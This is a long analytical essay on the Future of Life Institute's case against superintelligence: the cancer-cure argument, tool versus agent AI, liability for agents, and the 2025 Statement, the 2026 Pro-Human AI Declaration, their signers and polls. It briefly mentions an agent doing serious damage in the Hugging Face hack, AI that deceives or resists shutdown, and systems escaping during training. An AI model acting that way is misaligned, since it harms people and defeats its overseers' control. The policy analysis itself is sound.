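AI executives often promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* explains that this promise is so powerful because, if it is true, anyone who wants to slow AI down is "essentially letting people die". Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures program, responded in March 2026 with a long essay, *AI vs Cancer*.

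Javorsky suggests first asking whether a lack of intelligence is holding back progress on a problem. If it is, she suggests asking whether current AI can supply that intelligence, and if it isn't, finding out what the real obstacle is. She thinks current AI already fills gaps in drug development, but she regards other obstacles as more important. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* lists these as the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives.

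How much AI could speed up drug development depends on which obstacle it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that a cancer drug takes four years of laboratory research and then eight years of trials and approval. An AI system that did all the research instantly would shorten the process by only a third. Now suppose one drug in ten succeeds in trials. If AI could predict failures well enough to raise that to one in two, researchers would need two sets of trials for each successful drug instead of ten.

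The second improvement is far larger, and a narrow model might achieve it. But it would have to learn from measurements of how drugs behave in patients. If nobody has taken those measurements, a more intelligent model can't simply deduce them. The Cancer AI Alliance is working on part of this problem with a system that lets researchers learn from patient data without identifying the patients.

Incentives are another kind of obstacle. Javorsky describes American health care as a coordination failure, in which everyone sees the system collapsing but nobody can escape the forces behind it. Hospitals are closing, and by 2030 drug companies face a $236 billion "patent cliff" as patents on existing medicines expire. She thinks the crisis also makes reform possible, and that current AI could help by reducing friction and aligning incentives. Hospitals, insurers and legislators would still have to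 agree to adopt a better health system even if a superintelligence designed one.

Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote in *F Cancer* that he agrees with much but not all of the essay. He particularly likes its objection to "technosolutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve such problems.

The opposing case can hold even if intelligence is not the only obstacle. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* asks readers to imagine that people would cure cancer by 2200 without advanced AI, and argues that advanced AI might well do it much sooner. An AGI could work on the other obstacles too, by designing better experiments, running laboratories and finding new ways to measure what happens inside a tumor. Javorsky's argument shows that superintelligence would not automatically lead to a cure, but not that tools would find one as quickly. A commenter on *The costs of caution*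 replied that curing cancer does not need AGI, and recommended a middle course between pursuing AGI and stopping AI development.

Aguirre concedes more than Javorsky's essay might suggest. He writes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He would still rather wait, since people can build AGI later.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so finding a complete cure eight years later would mean roughly 80 million more deaths, or 1% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one percentage point. The threshold would be several times higher if AGI could also end most other deaths. Aguirre thinks the danger is far greater than that, so he can easily justify the delay, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should reject it.

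The example therefore supports the institute's case against rushing to superintelligence better than its case against agents. A model that predicts how a protein folds is plainly a tool. But Javorsky also wants AI to reduce medical bureaucracy, and the most useful system for that might be an agent that finds a suitable trial for a patient, requests the records, fills in the forms and books the appointments.

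### Would agents replace tools anyway?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the classic case that tool AIs cannot last. The first of its two arguments is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so an agent of equal ability will be faster and cheaper. A trading program that needed approval for every trade would lose to one that did not.

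The second argument is that agents are also better at thinking. A system that learns to choose actions can use the same skill to choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and which software or databases to use. A developer who prevents a model from making these choices will get worse answers. Reasoning models such as o3 are evidence for this. OpenAI trained o3 partly by rewarding successful results, and the model chooses the intermediate steps it takes before it answers.

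The software that turns such a model into an agent can be very short. It prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. The hospital's composite system is also easy to convert, and the hospital would have a reason to do it, because the doctor is the slowest and most expensive part. If the software bypassed the doctor and passed each result straight to the next step, the hospital would have an agent without changing any of the models. Limits on access can help while a model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can block such uses, but they don't work once people can download it.

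Businesses now use agents for ordinary tasks. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems book travel, move money and negotiate terms, with less human supervision at each step. In his January talk, Aguirre himself pointed out that Claude could already write and improve its own code. This is roughly what Branwen's essay predicted.

The greatest achievements of 2026 also make it harder to believe that tools provide almost all the benefit. Claude is a general system, and it must have taken a huge number of steps that no person approved while helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Under Aguirre's test, it was at or near the boundary of AGI at the time. But a mathematician worked with it and a computer checked the result, which is close to how Aguirre wants people to use a powerful tool. A sensible version of his program would allow AI to work unsupervised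 on a problem whose answer people can verify, as long as it cannot act on anything else.

Agents also have limits. Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own work, and they did not meet its standard for an employee. The Hugging Face hack showed that an agent can do serious damage while pursuing the task its developer set. Many businesses would still be wise to pay someone to check an agent's work when a mistake would be expensive.

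Some economists and computer scientists doubt that the success of AI agents was inevitable. According to Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thinks researchers had other visions, in which AI would complement people, but that the AI community "never got on board with them". Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, agree that too much research aims at automation and too little at helping people and AI work together. Narayanan co-wrote the AI Snake Oil newsletter's attack on the pause letter, so the institute's positive program appeals to some people who reject its warnings. *Nature* published a similar appeal in August, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026).

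If they are right, agents are ahead partly because companies have spent so much more on them, and better-funded tools could catch up in some kinds of work. That only partly answers Branwen's first argument, because a business can still save money by removing the person who approves each step.

Laws can prevent that saving. Regulators require airlines to carry two pilots, for example, even though software can fly a plane for most of a journey. Branwen predicts what happens when people are free to choose, and Aguirre wants regulation because he broadly agrees. The objection therefore defeats a plan that relies on companies to choose tools voluntarily, but it doesn't defeat Aguirre's.

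The objection is harder to answer when it concerns competition between countries. *A Path to Human Autonomy* quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that advances in automation give such a large competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". An airline has to follow the rules of any country where it lands, but a company abroad could use agents to make cheaper products and sell them in a country that restricts agents. Tool AI would then need an international agreement for economic reasons as well as for safety.

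### Making developers answer for their agents

Aguirre treats an agent's autonomy as a reason to hold its developer more responsible for the harm it does, though the developer may be tempted to say that the machine acted on its own. His 2025 proposal for strict liability and the framework in *A Better Path* both take this approach. Developers could still sell agents, but they would have to bear more of the risk.

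The think tank interface similarly argues that responsibility for AI agents should move to developers as users lose control. It points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself beyond a certain level. *Acting with AI* (2026) divides the cases more finely. It argues that if a person uses the AI only as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings is enough. If the person and the AI plan together, courts could borrow the test they use for independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the work. The paper treats an agent that drifts into harm by itself as a separate case.

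Whether liability would favor tools depends on how often agents fail. Suppose a company pays an employee $60,000 a year to approve its AI system's payments. Without the employee, there is a 1% chance each year of a $2 million loss, or $20,000 a year on average. Even if the developer had to cover the loss and raised its price to match, the company would save $40,000 a year by using the agent. If the chance were 5%, the average cost would be $100,000 a year, and the company would keep the employee.

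Liability would therefore discourage careless agents, but its effect would weaken as agents became more reliable. People would also trust highly reliable agents with the most power. Because the price of these agents would no longer deter buyers, limiting them would depend mainly on the compute caps and the licensing of AGI.

European law has been moving away from what Aguirre wants. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and that another proposal, the Digital Omnibus, has pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027 or 2028.

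## What did its 2025 and 2026 declarations demand, and who signed?

Aguirre's program fills many pages with thresholds, tiers and legal definitions, but the institute has asked the public to support two much shorter texts. The Statement on Superintelligence, which it launched on October 22, 2025, calls in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it released on March 4, 2026, repeats that demand among 33 principles, many of them about children, family life, work and the liability of AI companies.

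### One sentence, two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports that work.

The institute distinguishes tools from superintelligence in an introduction above that sentence. "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity," it writes, but many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It then lists the fears this raises, from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. The sentence itself does not mention tools, so signers can support the prohibition without accepting the institute's view of what companies should build instead.

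The Statement also leaves out much of the institute's program. It would not pause current training runs or cap compute, and it does not mention AGI, so a company could build AGI without breaching it.

Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The Statement's introduction keeps the institute's usual standard of "essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lowers this to "most cognitive tasks". (The release is now dated March 2026, five months after the launch.) A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and strategy but often misread pictures might count as superintelligence under the release but not under the Statement. The institute also doesn't say who would judge whether the two conditions had been met, or how many scientists or voters would have to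 agree.

Signers disagree about whether the declaration is a ban. Russell says in the release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause the institute wanted in 2023. The text fits both descriptions, since companies would have to stop trying to build superintelligence at once, but the prohibition could later end.

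The signatories also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, considers superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Both could sign the same sentence because it doesn't say whether its conditions will ever be met. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained instead about AI that grooms children, produces "slop" and makes fortunes from advertising, and said this was what companies meant by superintelligence. Few AI researchers would define the word that way, but his complaint resembles much of what the institute put into its next declaration.

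### Who signed the Statement?

The list had over 700 names at launch. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gave a higher figure the same day, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000. The list had about 65,000 names by the end of the month, according to the institute's newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

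The total reached 134,015 signatures by spring 2026, more than four times the number on the pause letter by its first summer. Nearly half of the 134,015 came in the first ten days. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page still gave the same figure in November 2026, so either people had stopped signing or the institute had stopped updating the count. When the total was 71,390, the institute noted that 5,000 of the signatures came from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group that claims 23 million members worldwide.

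The range of prominent signers is more unusual than the total. The AI researchers included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The national security figures included Susan Rice, who advised President Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signers included President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The institute counted five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of October, along with seven former members of Congress from both parties.

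Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why two donors signed this statement after declining to support other calls to pause AI. They regard avoiding existential risk from superintelligence and ending global warming as the two preconditions for any good future.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the best-known leaders of AI companies did not. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ought to sign because all three had said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time. Musk had signed the pause letter. In May 2023, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had signed another one-sentence statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority".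 It was probably easier for company leaders to sign because it did not call for companies to refrain from building anything.

### "Would not feel nice to sign"

Mowshowitz signed the Statement and also recorded the argument it started. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written under the name thezvi, he places the Statement between the two texts of 2023, as it goes further than naming a priority but would not halt work on ordinary AI. He now thinks he was wrong to welcome the pause letter, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI.

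The main critic was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier that year. Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly because it named no workable mechanism. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But a global body able to prevent that would need almost unchecked power, which he thought would be worse. He said any real policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

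The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can announce what they want before they agree on how to get it. He doubted that a prohibition had to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. He argued that a vague statement is useful because it creates common knowledge, which is also the institute's stated aim.

Common knowledge requires more than a widely shared opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately oppose a race to superintelligence, but each thinks only ten colleagues agree. They may all be unwilling to risk proposing a law. If all 60 sign a public list, even one that contains no plan, each learns that they have a majority and that the others know it too.

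Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to carry out. He has a point, because an inspector can check workers' ages at a factory, but a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training it.

Ball then said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence, but the condition about safety troubled him. He could not see how existing research would continue under it. Scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence to learn whether they could control one, and a prohibition might forbid those experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like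 Ball.

A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter raised a different objection to the conditions, asking whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met them. Probably very few have met both in advance. But governments already require evidence of safety before a company may sell a medicine or open a nuclear plant, so the demand for proof is less unusual than the demand for public approval. Even in those cases, regulators decide whether the evidence is sufficient without waiting for broad scientific agreement.

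Ball was right that the details would be much less attractive than the sentence. Many people who signed the Statement might refuse to sign the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which includes close monitoring of chips and restrictions on research. Alexander's reply still holds, because a public demand can make governments look for a better mechanism, but the signatures don't show support for any particular mechanism.

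Mowshowitz argued that the Statement would barely restrict the industry for several years. He read it as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence, which the Statement's loudest critics did not expect soon. His argument is weaker at the end of 2026, now that Anthropic has warned investors about a dramatic acceleration. Tegmark and Ball later debated a ban, including the risks of one country imposing it alone, in *Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

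### Behind closed doors in New Orleans

Meanwhile, Tegmark was assembling a different kind of coalition. NBC News reported that the organizers drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several gatherings and finalized it after a larger meeting in New Orleans. The most detailed account, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) in The Verge, describes about 90 people at a Marriott hotel who did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

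The meeting probably took place in late January 2026. The heading of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the institute's conference page both give January 26 to 28, though Nguyen puts it in early January. The organizations listed on the conference page include the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, Progressive Democrats of America, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, several parents' groups and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Taking part did not commit an organization to endorse the result.

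The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Javorsky told Nguyen this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies' views dominate other events through their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the Asilomar AI Principles. Aguirre said the new text was not an attempt to redo those principles. Some of his former colleagues now ran companies that were racing to build AGI, and he thought the US government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

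In his opening talk, Aguirre asked for principles that offered a constructive alternative to replacing people, according to Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum. Her summary then covers whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, erode human dignity, or weaken freedom and privacy. In one session, participants compared the largest technology platforms to feudal manors and suggested that the digital age might need its own Magna Carta. In another, they worried about despair among young men and about churches that felt unprepared for AI. The three questions in Richardson's summary correspond closely to three of the declaration's five groups of principles. The other two groups, on human control and corporate responsibility, cover subjects the institute had worked on for years.

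The participants agreed quickly. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of them. That is impressive for a group that included socialists and Trump supporters, but the organizers had chosen the guests and left out the people most likely to object. A company might have asked, for example, how to let people delete their personal data from training sets and from inferences drawn from it, as one principle demands. Deleting a file is easy, but removing its influence from a finished model may require retraining the model.

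### The 33 principles

The table shows how the declaration arranges its principles.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches for powerful AI; no race to superintelligence; no AI that copies itself or resists shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts; widely shared prosperity |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots; labels on AI-generated content; no AI that replaces family and friends |
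| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; free speech and religious practice; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives; professional duties for AI in medicine, law and therapy |

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles. The conference page lists one principle, on companies being honest about what their systems can do, under two headings, which may explain why Dawn counts one extra.

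On superintelligence, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* closely follows the Statement. It would prohibit development until scientists broadly agree that "it can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The word "can" replaces the Statement's "will", which slightly weakens the condition. If researchers found a safe method that doubled the cost, they might agree that a company could build superintelligence safely but doubt that a company in a race would pay for it. That would satisfy the declaration's scientific condition but not the Statement's.

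Another principle, which could affect companies much sooner, forbids designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". The ban would remain even with scientific consensus or a public vote to lift it. Its scope depends on how regulators interpret "autonomously". AI already writes most of the code at leading labs. A strict regulator might object to that, while a lenient one might object only if no person approved the changes.

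The preamble describes "a race to replace" people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. Its alternative is a path on which "trustworthy and controllable AI tools amplify rather than diminish human potential". This is the declaration's clearest endorsement of tool AI, but only the institute signed the preamble. The other signatories agree "with the spirit" of the principles, and none of the 33 principles mentions tools. The declaration, like the Statement, is therefore better evidence that its supporters want to prohibit superintelligence than that they accept the institute's alternative.

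The preamble also warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The document links to Altman's blog post *The Merge*, apparently as an example. Its list of dangers includes threats to national security, prosperity, privacy, democracy, childhood, family and faith, but omits human extinction, which the institute had named in the introduction to the Statement.

The 2026 declaration shifted the emphasis to harms that people can already see. One principle would require companies to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. Others would bar companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to AI or designing products that cause addiction. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children and for catastrophes. The institute's introduction to the 2025 Statement listed job losses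 and threats to freedom, but the Statement itself made no demands about them. The 2026 declaration calls for broadly shared prosperity and democratic support for decisions that transform work.

These demands vary greatly in precision. A legislature could enact the rule on labeling AI-generated content fairly quickly, but a court would find it hard to enforce "AI should not supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning," which is a moral judgment. The declaration proposes no compute caps, thresholds or international agency. It may also conflict with part of Aguirre's plan, because it opposes governments deciding AI's role in society by "unilateral" decree, whereas his plan would start with a pause that a US president could request alone.

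Autonomous weapons are another surprising omission. The institute had campaigned on the subject for years, and Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* program, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed AI should not control lethal weapons by itself. But the final text forbids only AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction.

### Why more organizations joined

Many of the declaration's best-known individual supporters, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Bengio, had already signed the Statement. The bigger change was the number of organizations backing it. More than 40 had done so when the declaration came out, according to Attack of the Fanboy, citing NBC News. The launch release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists backers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA,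 the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later listed 313 organizations and just over 900 people.

The Future of Life Institute told The Verge that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, had signed. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge published a correction.

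Each additional demand gives somebody a reason to refuse to sign. The institute reduced this problem by asking for agreement only with the spirit of the principles. Organizations could also qualify their support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published its own supplement alongside the declaration, and Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their data, endorsed the declaration with a reservation.

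The extra principles also gave organizations their own reasons to join. A teachers' union or a church whose members were worried about chatbots now could sign without an opinion on whether superintelligence is possible. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union's rules for AI in schools were remarkably close to the institute's views and that the two had been "on parallel tracks" without knowing it. Her union might have pressed for child safety alone, but she expected lawmakers to take more notice of a coalition that also included other unions, religious groups and some political opponents.

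These allies explain the danger very differently. In Hardin's release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. Alan Minsky of Progressive Democrats of America spoke to Nguyen about unequal wealth and companies that put profits ahead of basic protection. They could easily agree that AI companies should be liable for harm, but they might disagree about who should receive the revenue from a tax on those companies' profits. The declaration calls for shared prosperity but doesn't specify a tax or a payment, or how large either should be.

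Tegmark openly hopes to use child safety laws as a first step towards regulating superintelligence. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he would start with children because the issue was so "winnable". He called the alliance behind it "the Bernie to Bannon coalition", with "Bernie" referring to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Under his plan, a law would first require companies to show independent experts that their chatbots do not harm children. Once governments had accepted that AI companies must demonstrate safety before release, they could add other tests. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* describes the same strategy.

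The plan is sensible because it is much easier to pass a law about a harm that parents have already seen. Such a law would also create inspectors, testing methods and penalties that regulators could use again. But it would not automatically lead to the later steps. Governments test toys for choking hazards without testing them for every other danger, and some parents' groups may lose interest once chatbots are safer for children. Tests before release also come too late for a system that could escape during training. Preventing that requires controls on development, which the declaration supports but a child safety law would probably not include.

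### Did a million people sign?

The institute also wants support from ordinary people, and Ekō has been collecting signatures for the declaration. Its pages mention one million signatures only as a goal. Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) asks visitors to "help reach 1 Million signatures", and in November 2026 Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* was still asking for help in "getting one million people" to back the text. The Future of Life Institute hides the number of signatories in its list of open letters.

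There is no good evidence that a million people have signed the declaration. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) could give the impression that the campaign had passed its target by September, but the headline refers to people who back a demand, not people who signed a declaration, and the report gives no signature count.

People who use these petitions also agree to less than the listed endorsers do. The table compares the main lists.

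| List | What people support | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition with two conditions | 134,015 |
| Declaration, listed endorsers | The spirit of 33 principles | 313 organizations and just over 900 people |
| Ekō's petition for the declaration | Its five headings | Target of one million |
| Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* | Human dignity, creativity, work and accountable companies | Target of one million |

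Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), the last petition in the table, asks people to support a future in which AI serves humanity. The text they sign does not mention superintelligence, so even a million signatures would not show that a million people support a prohibition. On its page for the declaration, Ekō attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and complains of harm done "to make the rich even more filthy rich". That language suits a left-leaning membership, but some of the declaration's conservative endorsers would probably avoid it.

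Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, another petition that appeared in autumn 2026, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and has the support of popular video creators. It belongs to the Center for AI Safety, so its signatures are separate from the institute's.

### Who is "pro-human"?

Minsky told Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right, but opposition did come, partly over its name. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring objects to groups skeptical of rapid AI deployment calling themselves pro-human, though he does not mention the institute or its declaration. He is a senior fellow at the Alliance for the Future, which advocates faster AI development.

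Siefring argues that people have usually flourished by adopting new tools and governing them wisely. The printing press, electricity and antibiotics caused disruption and anxiety, but each expanded what people could do. He expects AI to detect diseases earlier, bring specialist knowledge to rural clinics and give poor children the personal tutoring that only rich families could afford. He thinks delaying these benefits would also harm people, so he would judge a technology by its overall effect on health, knowledge and opportunity.

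He is right about the label. "Pro-human" implies opponents are against humans, although most also believe they are helping people. It also makes disagreements about evidence, such as whether a safety test would prevent more harm than it caused, look like disagreements about basic values.

His examples are less damaging to the declaration itself, because medical imaging software and tutoring programs that assist teachers are the sort of controllable tools the institute praises. Siefring also wants clear rules, accountability and safeguards against credible risks. He doesn't discuss superintelligence, and the history of the printing press offers little guidance about a machine that might make its own decisions. He assumes that human beings can "govern the tools they create," but the institute's main worry is that they may not be able to govern such a machine.

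They clearly differ on who should regulate AI and how cautiously. Siefring warns that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would slow useful products and favor large companies that can afford lawyers. That concern also applies to the declaration, which contains many requirements that a small developer might struggle to meet. The declaration aims to prevent AI monopolies, but it does not explain how to keep the cost of testing, labeling and liability from helping the biggest companies.

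## What do its polls show?

Signatures reveal little about people who didn't sign, so the institute published a national poll alongside each of its two declarations. In the first, from autumn 2025, 64% of US adults said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is provably safe and controllable. In the second, from February 2026, 69% of likely voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and 9% disagreed.

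Other pollsters have also found widespread worry about AI and majority support for regulating it. But the institute's wording probably made the opposition look smaller than it is, and few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

### The 2025 poll

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the two descriptions that respondents read. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to the institute's definition of AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows how respondents thought companies should develop each kind. Some of its figures come from subtracting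 one published number from another.

| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

Nearly half of the 64% who oppose building superhuman AI now would never allow it, which goes further than the institute's own demand. The rest would accept it once someone confirmed it was safe. If scientists did that, up to about two-thirds of adults might accept superhuman AI. The Statement on Superintelligence's condition about public support may therefore be easier to meet than its condition about scientific consensus.

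The Future of Life Institute overstated how little support its poll found for AI development. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5%. But Bryson Gillette also counts people who prefer normal business processes as supporters of development "under current conditions", which brings the total for superhuman AI to 16%. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his figure includes people who are content with normal business processes, have ambiguous views or have no opinion. Even without them, opponents outnumber supporters by four to one.

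The firm's own report contains a similar slip. Its summary says just under 10% of adults support developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but a later page gives 17%.

Most respondents had probably never thought much about superhuman AI, so the description could easily have influenced them. It said many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps "months or even weeks", a disputed forecast. Otherwise the description was reasonably balanced, and the firm asked about benefits as well as risks. Among adults, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

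Bryson Gillette also asked about several policies one at a time. It found that 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. But regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, even though companies can sell most software without anyone's approval. Among people who work on AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular policy, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. Because respondents didn't have to choose between policies, the 64% for a pause doesn't show that most adults would prefer it to milder rules.

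The institute also reported that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among respondents who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz asked whether AI could deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether respondents had heard about the dangers. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

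### The 2026 poll

The institute's second poll reached 1,004 likely voters through web panels on February 19 and 20, 2026. The published results don't name a pollster. *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes its method in almost the same words, so the same firm may have conducted both polls.

The voters first chose one statement from each of six opposing pairs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full statements and the results. The last pair produced the headline figure of 80% to 10%. One statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and called for human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other called for fast progress, few upfront restrictions, narrow liability and letting markets decide what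 works.

This pair of statements combines too many ideas. A voter who wanted strict privacy laws but no limit on AI's capabilities would probably have chosen the first statement, and so would a voter who wanted to ban superintelligence. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure support for any single demand.

The opposing statements were also weaker than the arguments the institute faces. In the pair about human control, voters preferred a statement calling for a dependable off-switch, by 77% to 11%, over one under which AI should "run with more independence because speed and scale matter". Few AI executives would put their case that way, and most would endorse the off-switch. None of the six pairs mentioned competition with China or the search for new medicines. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls the 80% to 10% result "a clear public mandate".

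After the six pairs, voters rated the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration one at a time. On the superintelligence principle, which used the declaration's own wording, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 45% |
| Somewhat agree | 24% |
| Not sure | 24% |
| Somewhat disagree | 7% |
| Strongly disagree | 2% |

The published questionnaire doesn't define superintelligence, which may explain why so many voters were unsure. They had also just read six sets of arguments for controlling AI. Some people often agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and disagreeing with the one on superintelligence meant rejecting "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public support". Support was weaker than for simpler ideas. For example, 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly.

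The institute accidentally tested how reliable the ratings were by including the principle that companies must be honest about what their AI can do twice, in identical words. The first time, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. When it appeared again 26 questions later, 76% agreed and 11% disagreed. The same people answered both times, so the sample cannot explain the change.

Strong disagreement rose later in the survey, probably because some respondents were tired or careless. The share who strongly disagreed was never above 4% on the first nine ratings and never below 6% on the last 21. In the second half of the survey, 8% said they strongly disagreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and it is hard to believe that many of them meant it. Small differences between an early principle and a late one therefore mean very little. The superintelligence principle was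 the third of 34 ratings, so it might have scored several points lower near the end.

The institute then reported the ranking incorrectly. In the March 2026 press release, Hardin wrote that 83% agreed with "the most popular principle", that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% with the second most popular, about exploiting children. In the full results, 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems, and three other principles scored at least 78%. The institute's summary also gives 77% for a principle about tracing who is responsible for harm, but the full results add up to 75%.

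The ranking in the press release probably came from the survey's last question, in which voters saw two principles and picked the one they supported more. Human control came first, winning 70% of its comparisons, and protecting children from exploitation came second with 69%. The press release seems to have combined this order with percentages from the earlier ratings.

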